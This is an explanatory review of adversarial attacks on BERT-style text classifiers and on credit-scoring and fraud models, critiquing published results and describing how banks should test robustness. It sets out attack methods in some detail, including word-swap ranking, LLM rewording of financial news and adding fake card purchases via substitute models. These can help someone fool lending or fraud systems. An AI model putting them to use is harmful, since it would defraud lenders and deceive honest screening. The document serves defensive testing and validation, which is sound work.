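*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduces TextFooler, which finds word swaps without a gradient. It is designed for an attacker who can see only a model's predictions and confidence scores. TextFooler ranks words by how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls when each is deleted. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it collects up to 50 close synonyms and drops any that have a different part of speech or that a separate similarity model judges to change the sentence too much. It then tests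 the rest on the target model. If several swaps change the decision, it keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. If none does, it keeps the swap that lowers confidence most and moves to the next word.

TextFooler is much more effective when it ranks words to choose which ones to change. On short movie reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% with ranking, but only to 68.3% when Jin and colleagues chose the same share of words at random.

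*Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Waghela, Sen and Rakshit, 2024) presents PGD-BERT-Attack. It adds gradient steps to the earlier BERT-Attack, which uses one BERT model to suggest words that fool another. The new attack also penalises changes in meaning and gives each token its own perturbation budget. The published update formula has no random start, so it is a step of the basic iterative method (BIM), despite the attack's name.

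The two attacks share several test datasets. The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after each attack, as reported in the two papers.

| Dataset | Before | After TextFooler | After PGD-BERT-Attack | Words changed by TextFooler | Words changed by PGD-BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| AG's News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 7.4% | 22.0% | 9.3% |
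| Yelp business reviews | 97.0% / 95.6% | 6.6% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 3.8% |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 12.3% | 11.7% | 1.1% |

These figures imply that TextFooler changed 80% to 93% of BERT's correct decisions, and PGD-BERT-Attack 87% to 96%. Waghela and colleagues didn't run TextFooler themselves, so differences in setup may account for part of the gap. On these datasets, their method lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 3.2 percentage points more than BERT-Attack, which they did include.

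The paper's description of PGD-BERT-Attack is also unclear. It describes turning text into token numbers and then adding gradient steps to the "input tokens". Token numbers are arbitrary labels, so these steps make sense only for embeddings, and the paper doesn't explain how the altered embeddings become words again. It also describes projecting the text with ResNet, a network for images, to keep the changes visually imperceptible. Another team couldn't reproduce the results from this description, so they are weak evidence that gradients improve on TextFooler's approach.

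Both sets of results are mainly of historical interest because they concern the original BERT and general text. Recent work on financial sentiment tests FinBERT against reworded sentences, not BIM or PGD, so it doesn't show how the model would perform if BIM perturbed its embeddings.

### When can a rewording fool FinBERT?

In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive a condition for when a small rewording can change FinBERT's label. They measure differences in meaning with a second model, Sentence-BERT, which gives each sentence an embedding of length 1. Sentences with similar meanings should have embeddings that are close together. The attacker can use any rewording whose embedding is within a distance $\eta$, the perturbation budget, of the original's. A distance of 0.3, for example, corresponds to a cosine similarity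 of 0.955.

To get a formula, they treat rewording as a small, continuous change along a limited number of directions, and assume that both models respond in proportion. A flip is then possible exactly when

$$\eta\sqrt{\Sigma} > \gamma, \qquad \Sigma = w^\top J_M B^{-1} J_M^\top w, \qquad B = J_P^\top J_P$$

Here $\gamma$ is FinBERT's margin, the distance between the sentence and the nearest decision boundary inside the model. The unit vector $w$ points across that boundary. The matrices $J_M$ and $J_P$ contain how fast FinBERT's and Sentence-BERT's representations change along each direction of rewording. The quantity $\sqrt{\Sigma}$ is the most that the margin can shrink per unit of Sentence-BERT distance.

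Suppose there are two directions of rewording. A unit change in the first reduces FinBERT's margin by 3 and moves the Sentence-BERT embedding by 1. A unit change in the second reduces the margin by only 1, but moves the Sentence-BERT embedding by just 0.2. If the two movements in Sentence-BERT are at right angles, then

$$\Sigma = \frac{3^2}{1^2} + \frac{1^2}{0.2^2} = 9 + 25 = 34$$

and $\sqrt{\Sigma}$ is about 5.83. With a margin of 2, a flip needs a budget above 2/5.83, or about 0.34. The second direction contributes more to the attack, although it affects FinBERT less, because Sentence-BERT hardly registers it. An attacker gains most where the two models disagree about how much a sentence has changed.

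The same comparison is exact for logistic regression, but FinBERT's response is only approximately linear for small changes.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested their condition on Financial PhraseBank, a public collection of financial sentences labeled for sentiment by human annotators. They drew 200 sentences on which all annotators agreed and kept the 190 that FinBERT classified correctly.

The first test used "soft tokens", which replace each word with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. Like BIM on embeddings, this produces inputs that nobody could type. The condition predicted that FinBERT's label would flip for about 76% of sentences at the largest budget. A check of the linear approximation used a mixture with only about 42% of the weight on the original token. The approximation matched FinBERT's response up to a budget of about 0.03, then increasingly overstated it.

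The second test used real sentences. An AI paraphrasing attack was able to reword 185 of them, with a median of 35 rewordings per sentence left after filtering.

| Test | Share of sentences with a flip |
|---|---|
| Predicted by the condition at the largest budget | 97% |
| Found with 4 rewordings per sentence | 11% |
| Found with 25 rewordings per sentence | 31% |
| Found with all available rewordings | 39% |

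The gap between 97% and 39% has at least two causes. The linear formula overstates how easily FinBERT changes its answer, especially since every rewording exceeded a budget of about 0.25, which is already far beyond the range where the approximation worked. The search also covered few of the possible changes and left most of the direction that would shrink the margin fastest unexplored, so a more thorough search might have found more flips.

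The condition was better at ranking sentences. The predicted budget for a flip is the margin divided by $\sqrt{\Sigma}$. It separated sentences that flipped within the median budget from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.91. Its rank correlation with the smallest budget that produced a flip was 0.58, and it was always lower than that budget. A bank could use the predicted budget to decide which sentences to test more thoroughly, but not to set a safe limit on rewording.

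The correlation should include only sentences whose label flipped, and the paper gives their number as 184, but a 39% flip rate among 185 sentences would give about 72. The lower figure may count only flips within the tested budgets or towards the closest rival label, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Rewriting financial news with a language model

The rewordings in the FinBERT study came from an attack that Leippold and Can Turetken (2024) introduced in *Battle of Transformers*. The attack instructs GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to rewrite financial sentences and uses embedding similarity to keep the meaning close to the original. According to tommijohnsen's summary in the blog post *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, FinBERT changed its label for 30% of the attacked PhraseBank sentences, and for 54% and 50% on two other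 datasets of financial tweets and headlines. FinGPT, a larger financial language model, changed its label for 22% on PhraseBank and just over 40% on the others.

Can Türetken's master's thesis, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*, also reports larger errors for FinBERT than for FinGPT, with mean absolute errors of up to 0.67 and 0.48 respectively. It is less clear how much the attacker must know about the model. A blogger calls the attack black-box and says it uses no gradients, whereas Leippold and Can Türetken call it white-box.

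The blogger lists numbers without directional words as one of the models' recurring weaknesses. For example, a model that relies on words such as "up" may miss the rise in a sentence saying that profit was €12 million, compared with €9 million a year earlier. Methods that count words from a fixed list are even easier to fool. *Sentiment Spin* (2023) reports that rewriting with GPT-3, an earlier language model, fooled such methods on close to 99% of PhraseBank's negative sentences.

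### Swaps that change the financial meaning

A swap that sounds harmless in ordinary English can change a financial fact. These invented examples show how the effect on the correct label varies:

| Original | Replacement | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Profit rose" | "Profit climbed" | Almost nothing |
| "At least ten job cuts" | "At most ten job cuts" | The fact changes, but the news is still negative |
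| "Net profit of €5m" | "Gross profit of €5m" | The company may now have made a net loss |
| "May cut its dividend" | "Will cut its dividend" | A possible cut becomes a certain one |

Published adversarial rewordings can change the meaning of the original text. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) includes machine-generated rewordings of a PhraseBank sentence about job losses. One says "at least ten jobs" and another "a maximum of 10 jobs", which can't both match the original. A third says the company "reduced the reduction of ten jobs", which is hard to interpret and, if read literally, reverses the news.

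For a sentiment classifier, a word swap is acceptable if it leaves the correct label unchanged, even if it alters a fact. Changing the number of job cuts in a sentence can therefore be a valid attack if the news remains equally negative, but not if the bank also extracts that number from the sentence. Jin and colleagues similarly note that replacing "kid" with "girl" may leave a sentence's sentiment unchanged but affect whether the sentence follows from another.

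Human readers can check whether an attack has changed a text's correct label. In a test of TextFooler on 100 movie reviews, Jin and colleagues' judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time. In some of the remaining 8%, the attack may have changed the correct label. The judges were native English speakers with a university-level education, which is enough for movie reviews, but labeling sentences about dividends or loan covenants requires knowledge of finance.

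Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari seem to go too far in treating any rewording that passes the Sentence-BERT filter and flips the label as unambiguous evidence of vulnerability. Sentence-BERT may fail to detect a change from "at least" to "at most", and by their own formula the best attacks use changes that it barely detects. Choosing whichever of 35 rewordings flips the label also makes it more likely that the chosen one changed the meaning. A flip shows that FinBERT's label conflicts with the Sentence-BERT filter's result, but a qualified reader has to judge which is correct.

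A tester can prevent some of these errors by blocking changes to numbers, negations, company names and accounting terms. Two readers can then label the original and altered sentences in random order, without knowing which is which. The tester counts only flipped predictions where the correct label stayed the same.

Attacks on trading models raise the same issue. The attack in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) alters tweets, and the one in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, alters the input to models that predict prices from events. One threat that Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) describe in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* is the use of invisible characters in a headline, which avoids the problem because human readers see no change.

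### Card payments as a sentence

A customer's payment history resembles a sentence in which each purchase is a word. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) used this similarity in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* to attack networks that predict a customer's age group, whether the customer will leave the bank, or whether a borrower will default. Their data came from three large financial institutions. Each transaction has an amount, a time and a merchant category code, such as grocery store or pharmacy. The networks give each code an embedding, as a language model does for a word.

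One difference is that customers can't rewrite their past purchases. They can only add new ones, so the most realistic attacks leave the existing history alone. An attack called Concat FGSM works as follows:

1. Add a chosen number of random purchases to the end of the history.
2. Calculate the gradient for the embedding of an added purchase.
3. Take an FGSM step on that embedding.
4. Replace the result with the nearest real merchant code.

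The attack can fill the new places one by one or all at once. Fursov and colleagues also tested a version that accepts only codes that are plausible according to a language model trained on payment histories. Another attack, Sampling Fool, uses no gradient. It draws replacement codes from the same kind of language model and, in their experiments, picked the most damaging of 100 altered histories.

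In transaction sequences, rounding to the nearest code solves the problem that embedding attacks have with text, because there is no grammar to break and every code corresponds to a type of purchase that someone could make. The true label is also less likely to change than it is with text. Adding a €3 purchase at a bookshop hardly affects a borrower's ability to repay, so if it changes the model's prediction from "default" to "repay", the new prediction is almost certainly no better founded than the old one.

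The attacker didn't need access to the bank's model. Fursov and colleagues trained the target model on 65% of the data and a substitute on the other 35%, then used the substitute to choose the purchases. They report that changing or adding no more than two transactions on average fooled the target with a probability of at least 0.8. The added purchases could be small.

The measure behind the 0.8 figure counts every changed prediction as a success, including changes from a wrong answer to the right one. On one of the age datasets, the main target network was correct for only 56% of customers before the attack. The attacks were also untargeted, so many of the successes on credit data may have made good customers look like defaulters. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 80% of risky borrowers could use these attacks to get a loan.

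It is also unclear how large a change two extra purchases make in the credit data. The paper gives an average history of 268 transactions, but its totals of 3.1 million transactions and 332,000 customers work out to only about nine each. Two purchases would add less than 1% to the longer history but over a fifth to the shorter one.

Fursov and colleagues tested adversarial training and a separate model that learns to recognise altered histories. These defences stopped most of the attacks but failed to stop one that sampled purchases from a language model. A bank that tests its defences only with gradient attacks could therefore miss an attack that uses no gradient.

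## What a robustness score shows and how it can mislead

If an attack finds a feasible change that turns a declined loan into an approved one, the model has a weakness under the test's threat model. Anyone with access to the model can confirm this by scoring the altered record. A failed attack shows only that this search, with these settings, found no such change. A better search may find one, as MOEVA did for most of the Lending Club loans where C-PGD had failed.

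Measured robustness is an upper limit because an attack can miss vulnerable loans. Suppose a lender attacks 1,000 loans that ended in default and that its model had correctly declined, and the attack gets 120 of them approved. At least 120 loans are then vulnerable. If a second attack gets 90 approved, including 40 that the first one missed, the minimum rises to 160. A tester should count each loan that at least one attack gets approved, because the average of the two success rates (10.5%) understates the known weakness (16%).

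### Checking that the attack was strong enough

Five checks can show whether a low success rate comes from the model or from a poor search.

| Check | Result if the first attack was strong | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | Success rate hardly changes | The attack stopped too early |
| Add random restarts | Success rate hardly changes | The attack got stuck on a lower peak of the loss |
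| Raise the budget | Success rate climbs towards 100%, unless frozen fields decide the outcome | The steps are too short or too few to reach the new limit, or the attack gets stuck |
| Run a gradient-free attack | It succeeds less often than the gradient attack | The gradient is zero or points the wrong way |
| Adapt the attack to the defence | Success rate hardly changes | The defence blocked the original attack but left the weakness in place |

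The last two checks matter most when a bank has added a defence. Suppose a lender rounds stated income to the nearest €1,000 before scoring it, and declines an applicant who states €41,400. Changing her income by a few euros doesn't affect the score, so the slope is zero, as it is in a decision tree, and PGD doesn't change her income. But if she states €41,500, the lender rounds it up to €42,000 and may approve the loan. An adapted attack ignores the rounding when it calculates the slope, but includes the rounding when it checks the decision. If the defence is a filter that rejects unusual applications, the adapted attack has to both fool the model and pass the filter.

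Published results can fail these checks too. Niewzwaag and colleagues tested two attacks on a neural network trained on Lending Club loans. The network caught 77.3% of defaulted loans before the attacks, 75.1% under DeepFool, and 69.8% under FGSM, which could change each field by at most 0.1. DeepFool has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, so it could have made the same changes as FGSM, and its weaker result reflects a poor search.

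Their PGD test passes the budget check. When the attack could change every feature, AUC fell from 0.86 at a budget of 0.02 to 0.74 at 0.1 and 0.07 at 0.4. At 0.4, the attack had almost completely reversed the ranking, yet accuracy was still 60%.

### Proving that no attack exists

Formal certification tries to prove that no allowed change can alter a decision. The formula for the lowest reachable score does this for logistic regression, and an exact search can do it for trees. One method for neural networks tracks the possible range of each value through the network.

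Suppose a tiny network computes $h = \max(0,\, 2a - b)$ from two features and declines an applicant if $h$ is above 0.2. The applicant's features are $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, and her budget lets her change each by at most 0.1. Then $a$ is at least 0.4 and $b$ is at most 0.5, so $2a - b$ is at least 0.3. This one calculation proves that the network will decline her however she changes her features within that budget.

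In a large network, the calculated ranges grow wider than the true ones because the method treats related quantities as independent. If one unit outputs $a$ and another outputs $-a$, their sum is always 0, but adding their ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that an attack exists.

Attacks and certificates together give a range for the share of loans that are vulnerable. If attacks get 160 of the 1,000 loans approved and certificates cover 700 others, that share is between 16% and 30%. Baviskar notes that certification often scales poorly to tables with many features and mixed kinds of rules. A certificate also holds only for changes within the budget used in the proof, so an applicant who falsifies more than that may still succeed.

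### Turning the budget into money

A budget of 0.1 can allow a small exaggeration or a huge one, depending on how the tester scaled the data. Niewzwaag and colleagues scaled each field so that its lowest value was 0 and its highest was 1. Yearly income in their raw Lending Club file runs from $0 to $8,706,582, so 0.1 of the range is about $870,700. An applicant with the median income of $64,000 could claim to earn over $934,000. If Niewzwaag and colleagues had divided income by its standard deviation, as Zeng and colleagues did with their data, 0.1 would be about $6,200.

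The study probably allowed much smaller changes in income than $870,700, because the researchers removed implausible values first. They don't give the cut-offs, but the size of their test sets implies that about 391,200 loans remained. *LendingClub notebook*, a public analysis of the same file, has 395,219 loans after dropping incomplete records, so the outlier filter probably removed about 1%. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), which appears to use the same file, puts the 99th percentile of income at $250,000. If the filter removed incomes above that level, a budget of 0.1 would allow a change of about $25,000.

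The table applies the same calculation to the four numerical fields that the attacks could change. "Revolving" credit is mostly credit-card debt.

| Field | 0.1 of the full range | 0.1 of the range up to the 99th percentile | 0.1 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $870,658 | $25,000 | $6,164 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 1,000 points | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Revolving balance | $174,327 | $8,351 | $2,059 |
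| Share of revolving credit in use | 89 points | 9.8 points | 2.4 points |

Cutting all four fields at the 99th percentile would probably have removed more than 1% of the loans, so at least some real allowances were larger than those in the middle column.

The fields also depend on each other. According to the data dictionary in *LendingClub notebook*, Lending Club calculated the debt-to-income ratio from the applicant's stated income. If someone with a ratio of 16.9% raises her stated income from $64,000 to $89,000, the ratio must fall to 12.2%. An attack that makes the same change to income but lowers the ratio to 13.3% produces an inconsistent record. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks don't fully capture such constraints.

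A fixed dollar limit still lets lower earners exaggerate their income by a larger percentage. An extra $6,164 is a 10% exaggeration for someone earning $64,000 but 31% for someone earning $20,000. A tester could instead cap the change at a percentage of income or at the largest discrepancy the lender's staff would let pass. Zeng and colleagues recommend adding budgets based on money, profit and the attacker's costs.

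### From a lower AUC to a financial loss

Baviskar attacked a small neural network trained on credit data, changing each feature by at most 0.05 standard deviations. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, enough for every feature to reach that limit from any starting point.

| Measure | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.735 | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| Average calibration gap | 4.5 points | 6.5 points | 8.1 points |
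| Brier score | 0.182 | 0.199 | 0.217 |
| Expected loss | 15,071 | 15,833 | 15,841 |
| Value at risk (95%) | 37,376 | 37,912 | 38,141 |
| Expected shortfall (95%) | 53,814 | 54,029 | 54,192 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so a lower score is better. Value at risk is the loss that the portfolio should exceed only 5% of the time, and expected shortfall is the average loss in that worst 5%. All three loss figures are in notional units.

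Under PGD, expected loss rises by 5.1%, value at risk by 2.0% and expected shortfall by 0.7%. The paper presents the 5% as the economic impact of the attack. However, it calculates expected loss as

$$\text{EL} = \sum_i \text{PD}_i \times \text{LGD}_i \times \text{EAD}_i$$

where $\text{PD}_i$ is the default probability that the model predicts for borrower $i$, $\text{LGD}_i$ is the share of the debt that the bank would lose in a default, and $\text{EAD}_i$ is the amount owed at that point. The attack changes only the predicted probabilities. The 5% is therefore a change in the bank's forecast, and real losses could move the other way.

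Suppose 100 people each apply for €10,000, and the bank loses half of any loan that defaults. The model gives the 80 who would repay a 15% chance of default and the 20 who would default a 40% chance. It therefore forecasts 20 defaults and a loss of €100,000. After an untargeted attack, the probabilities might be 18% and 34%. The forecast loss rises to €106,000, because the good borrowers outnumber the bad ones. If only the 20 future defaulters lie, the forecast loss falls to €94,000.

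If the bank declines everyone who scores above 35%, it turns down all 20 future defaulters before the attack and loses nothing. After they lie, it approves them and loses €100,000. AUC stays at 1 because every defaulter still scores higher than everyone else. AUC can also fall without losing the bank any money, if the attack only reorders people whom the bank would approve anyway.

The paper's results fit the pattern of an untargeted attack. Its calibration plots show predicted default rates above the real ones among high-risk borrowers, and the total forecast rises. Yet the paper concludes from the missed defaults that the bank would underestimate its losses. To estimate the actual loss, a tester would keep the bank's approval threshold constant, attack only the defaulted loans that the model had declined, and add up the losses on those that the attack gets approved.

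Baviskar also reports that the model's explanations often change before its AUC falls, which could give a bank an early warning. The change is measured by how similar a record's SHAP values are before and after the attack. The paper gives no figures for this similarity, and AUC had already dropped to about 0.712 at the smallest budget tested, 0.01. A bank would also struggle to use this measure on live applications, since it requires the original record and a dishonest applicant submits only the altered one.

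### Training on attacked records

Adversarial training is the most common defence in these studies. In its standard form, it looks for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner part is the attack on each record, and the outer part adjusts the model to do well on the results. In practice, training repeats these steps:

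1. Take a batch of records and attack the current model with PGD.
2. Keep the correct outcome for each altered record.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered records, usually together with the originals.
4. Attack the adjusted model again on the next batch.

The fourth step exposes the model to attacks on its newest weaknesses. If the tester generates the attacked records only once, the model can learn to recognise those records and remain weak against new ones.

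Baviskar generated new attacks at every training step. The network's AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.743 without an attack and from 0.658 to 0.666 under PGD. This recovered only about a tenth of the AUC lost to the attack, although Baviskar describes it in the abstract as a substantial amount of the lost performance. The attack still lowered the AUC by about 0.077, the same as before, so the network seems to have become slightly better overall without becoming harder to attack. Calibration under attack improved much more, with the average gap falling from 8.1 to about 3 percentage points.

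*Graph neural networks for credit default prediction*, in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, reports that its models were more stable under FGSM and PGD attacks after adversarial training and lost no performance on unaltered data. The models link each borrower to others with similar finances and learn from the whole group.

### Peer-to-peer loans under attack

Niewzwaag and colleagues compared many combinations of training and attack on their Lending Club data, using a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers and a transformer for tabular data. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool could change the four numerical fields listed in the budget table above. Salt-and-pepper noise could also change the loan's purpose and the applicant's zip code. The gradient attacks were targeted, aiming to have defaulted loans classified as "fully paid".

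The first results are for ordinary models without any defence. They are averages over five test sets of about 62,600 loans each.

| Model | AUC, no attack | AUC, FGSM | AUC, PGD | AUC, DeepFool | AUC, noise | Defaults caught, no attack / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 | 75.8% / 65.0% |
| Neural network | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 | 77.3% / 69.7% |
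| Transformer | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 | 75.9% / 65.6% |

PGD makes the neural network miss about 940 more of the roughly 12,300 defaulted loans in each test set. That is about 10% of the defaults it had caught, yet its AUC falls by only 0.029, which may look harmless. The network's decisions on repaid loans don't change, so this attack matches the interests of risky borrowers better than the untargeted attacks do.

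For each defence, the researchers trained new models on 80% ordinary loans and 20% attacked ones. The next table gives the transformer's AUC. FGSM and PGD share a column because their results are identical to three decimal places.

| Training data | No attack | FGSM / PGD | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loans only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
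| With PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| With DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| With noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| With a mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

After training on FGSM, the transformer ranks attacked loans better (0.980) than unaltered ones (0.901). It catches 94.4% of defaulters with altered applications but only 68.4% of those with unaltered ones. An attack that makes a model more accurate has failed, so the score on attacked loans needs another explanation.

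### How the attack gives defaulters away

The attacks appear to have altered only defaulted loans. FGSM moves each changeable field by the same amount, so the altered loans share a shift that repaid loans don't have. If every attacked defaulter's income is $25,000 higher and the revolving balance $8,000 lower, a model can learn to associate that shift with default. Niewzwaag and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They explain that the models learn to recognise a fixed shift, which makes the altered defaults easier to separate, but they still present the scores as a large gain in robustness.

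After FGSM training, the logistic regression has an AUC of 0.898 on unaltered loans and 0.947 on attacked ones. FGSM computed on that same model could never raise AUC, because it would lower each defaulter's estimated risk or leave it unchanged, while the scores of repaying borrowers stayed the same. The researchers therefore almost certainly reused loans that they had altered to fool a different model, probably the ordinary logistic regression.

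In that case, the retrained model must count at least one of the attack's four changes against the applicant, since together they make defaulters look riskier. The reversed field could be income, which the attack raises because the ordinary model presumably treats a higher income as a sign of safety. An attacker who knew which field was reversed would move it the other way. If the field were income, the lender would also have trouble explaining to an honest applicant why a higher income counted against her.

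The paper says that training on DeepFool really does harden the decision boundary, because DeepFool makes only the smallest changes needed to cross the boundary, which keeps the altered records close to it. But the logistic regression trained this way scores slightly higher on DeepFool's records (0.904) than on unaltered ones (0.901), and a fresh attack on that model shouldn't raise its score. The case for mixed training has the same weakness, because the model has learned from every type of attack in the test.

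A fair test would run new attacks against each trained model. It should also include borrowers who exaggerate their income but repay, because a model that has learned to treat signs of exaggeration as proof of default would wrongly decline them.

Adversarial training with FGSM also made the transformer more lenient with unaltered applications. Its accuracy on them rose from 82.4% to 84.6%, which the paper counts as a benefit. It approved about 2,300 more good loans per test set but missed about 900 more defaults. Its AUC fell slightly, so the higher accuracy reflects this leniency, and a bank could get a similar effect by moving the approval threshold.

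### A possible leak in the loan data

An AUC of about 0.90 is unusually high for predicting loan defaults. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) found defaults difficult to predict from the usual features in a larger Lending Club dataset. Accuracy reached the high 90s only when the data included total payments received, which a lender can't know when deciding whether to make a loan. Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated their study on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer platform, and the same three types of model had an AUC of only 0.70 to 0.71.

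Zip codes in the Lending Club data may reveal the loan outcome. In *LendingClub notebook*, the addresses look computer-generated, and one zip code appears in both South Dakota and West Virginia. Invented zip codes shouldn't help predict repayment unless someone used the outcome to generate them.

The noise results fit this explanation. Noise is the only attack in the study that clearly swaps zip codes, and it lowered the neural network's AUC by 0.046 on Lending Club. On Prosper, where the applicant's state replaced the zip code, noise lowered it by 0.008. The study doesn't test for a leak, so a tester would have to retrain the models without the zip code to check for one.

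Data leakage would make the models look more robust to gradient attacks, because those attacks did not change the most informative field. On Prosper, PGD cut the neural network's AUC from 0.698 to 0.587, almost four times the drop on Lending Club. After adversarial training, the AUC was again implausibly higher under attack, at 0.822 under PGD compared with 0.703 on unaltered loans.

### Defences in FraudBench

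Zeng and colleagues compared adversarial training with input clipping and with the ensemble from their Square Attack test. Input clipping moves any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. On the last three datasets in the table, the attack followed the validity rules and changed only the fields in the mutability mask.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Input clipping | Ensemble |
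|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments (2013) | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

These are PR-AUC scores after the attack. The card-payment results are too noisy to rank the defences, with standard deviations of up to 0.300 and only about ten frauds in each test.

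Clipping could hardly have worked against this attack, because it changes only values more than three standard deviations from the average. With a budget of 0.1, an applicant can move her income from 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations above average, and clipping won't alter it. Clipping may have lowered the scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov because it removes extreme amounts that help reveal fraud.

Adversarial training made the biggest difference on Lending Club. A fifth of the loans in that dataset defaulted, so guessing would give a PR-AUC of 0.20 and a completely reversed ranking about 0.11. The undefended network's score of 0.105 is therefore as low as it can go. This explains why three of the four ways of handling validity gave the same score, since PR-AUC can't measure any further damage once the ranking is reversed.

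The adversarially trained network's 0.316 under attack is higher than the undefended network's 0.308 with no attack. The benchmark attacks each model after training it, so reused records probably don't explain this. Adversarial training may have improved the network's predictions generally, as seems to have happened in Baviskar's test. The comparison leaves out the adversarially trained network's score on unaltered loans, which would show how much the attack still lowers its score. The test also used the same attack as the training, so a different attack might expose other weaknesses.

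The ensemble's results don't show that combining models makes them easier to attack. On IEEE-CIS, it scored 0.063 after Square Attack, which had no rules to follow, and 0.030 in this test, where the attacker had to follow rules and could change fewer fields. Extra restrictions can't help an attacker, so the two attacks must have differed in strength. Each score is still an upper limit on robustness, but comparing the ensemble's 0.030 with the neural network's 0.412 requires equally strong attacks on both.

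### Results by demographic group

An average score can hide differences between groups of borrowers. Baviskar reports that the attack widened the gaps between sensitive groups in predicted risk and error rates, but gives no figures and doesn't identify the groups. Niewzwaag and colleagues raise the same concern but don't report results by group.

A model can apply the same formula to everyone and still be easier to fool in one group than in another. Suppose a bank correctly declines 1,000 applicants who would have defaulted in each of two groups. In the first group, 300 are close enough to the threshold that a €2,000 exaggeration would get them approved, compared with 100 in the second. The same exaggeration therefore succeeds for 30% of the declined applicants in the first group and 10% in the second.

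A defence can also affect honest applicants unequally. If a model learns to treat a high income combined with a low card balance as a warning sign, it may reject more good borrowers in a group where that combination is common. A tester should therefore compare the attack success rate and the share of good borrowers rejected in each group, before and after adding a defence.

Robustness scores for small groups are especially uncertain. If an attack succeeds on 12 of 60 loans, the measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 32%.

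### What a test report should state

Another team should be able to repeat the test from the report and judge whether the result applies to the bank's own customers. The report needs to include:

- the model version, the period the data covers, and the number of defaults or frauds in the test set
- the attacker's goal and knowledge, the number of queries allowed and the list of changeable fields
- the budget for each important field in euros, months or percentage points, as well as in scaled units
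- the validity rules, and whether the attack followed them during its search or the tester applied them afterwards
- the attack's step size, number of steps, restarts and starting point, and the decision threshold it used
- the results of the attack-strength checks, including any that failed
- for a model with a defence, whether the tester attacked the finished model afresh
- scores before and after the attack, with their uncertainty and with defaulters and repaying borrowers shown separately
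- the share of altered records that are valid, the number of valid flips, and the share of all flips that are valid, which Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting alongside PR-AUC
- the losses on bad loans or payments that the attack got approved, kept separate from changes in the model's own forecast
- success rates and wrongly declined applicants for each demographic group that the bank can lawfully and reliably measure

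## What bank regulators ask for and where attack tests fit

Bank regulators in the US, the EU and the UK want banks to know how well their models work, where they fail and what to do about those failures. None of these regulators requires a PGD test or sets a minimum robustness score. Attack tests can still supply some of the evidence banks need, mostly as part of model validation, the independent check on whether a model works as intended.

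### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three main US bank supervisors issued joint guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. The supervisors are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped model validation at US banks since 2011. The OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13.

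The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may need it too.

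This guidance defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition covers the neural networks and tree ensembles that score loans and payments. It excludes fixed rules, such as blocking every payment above €5,000 from a new device, even though a fraudster has to get past both the rules and the model.

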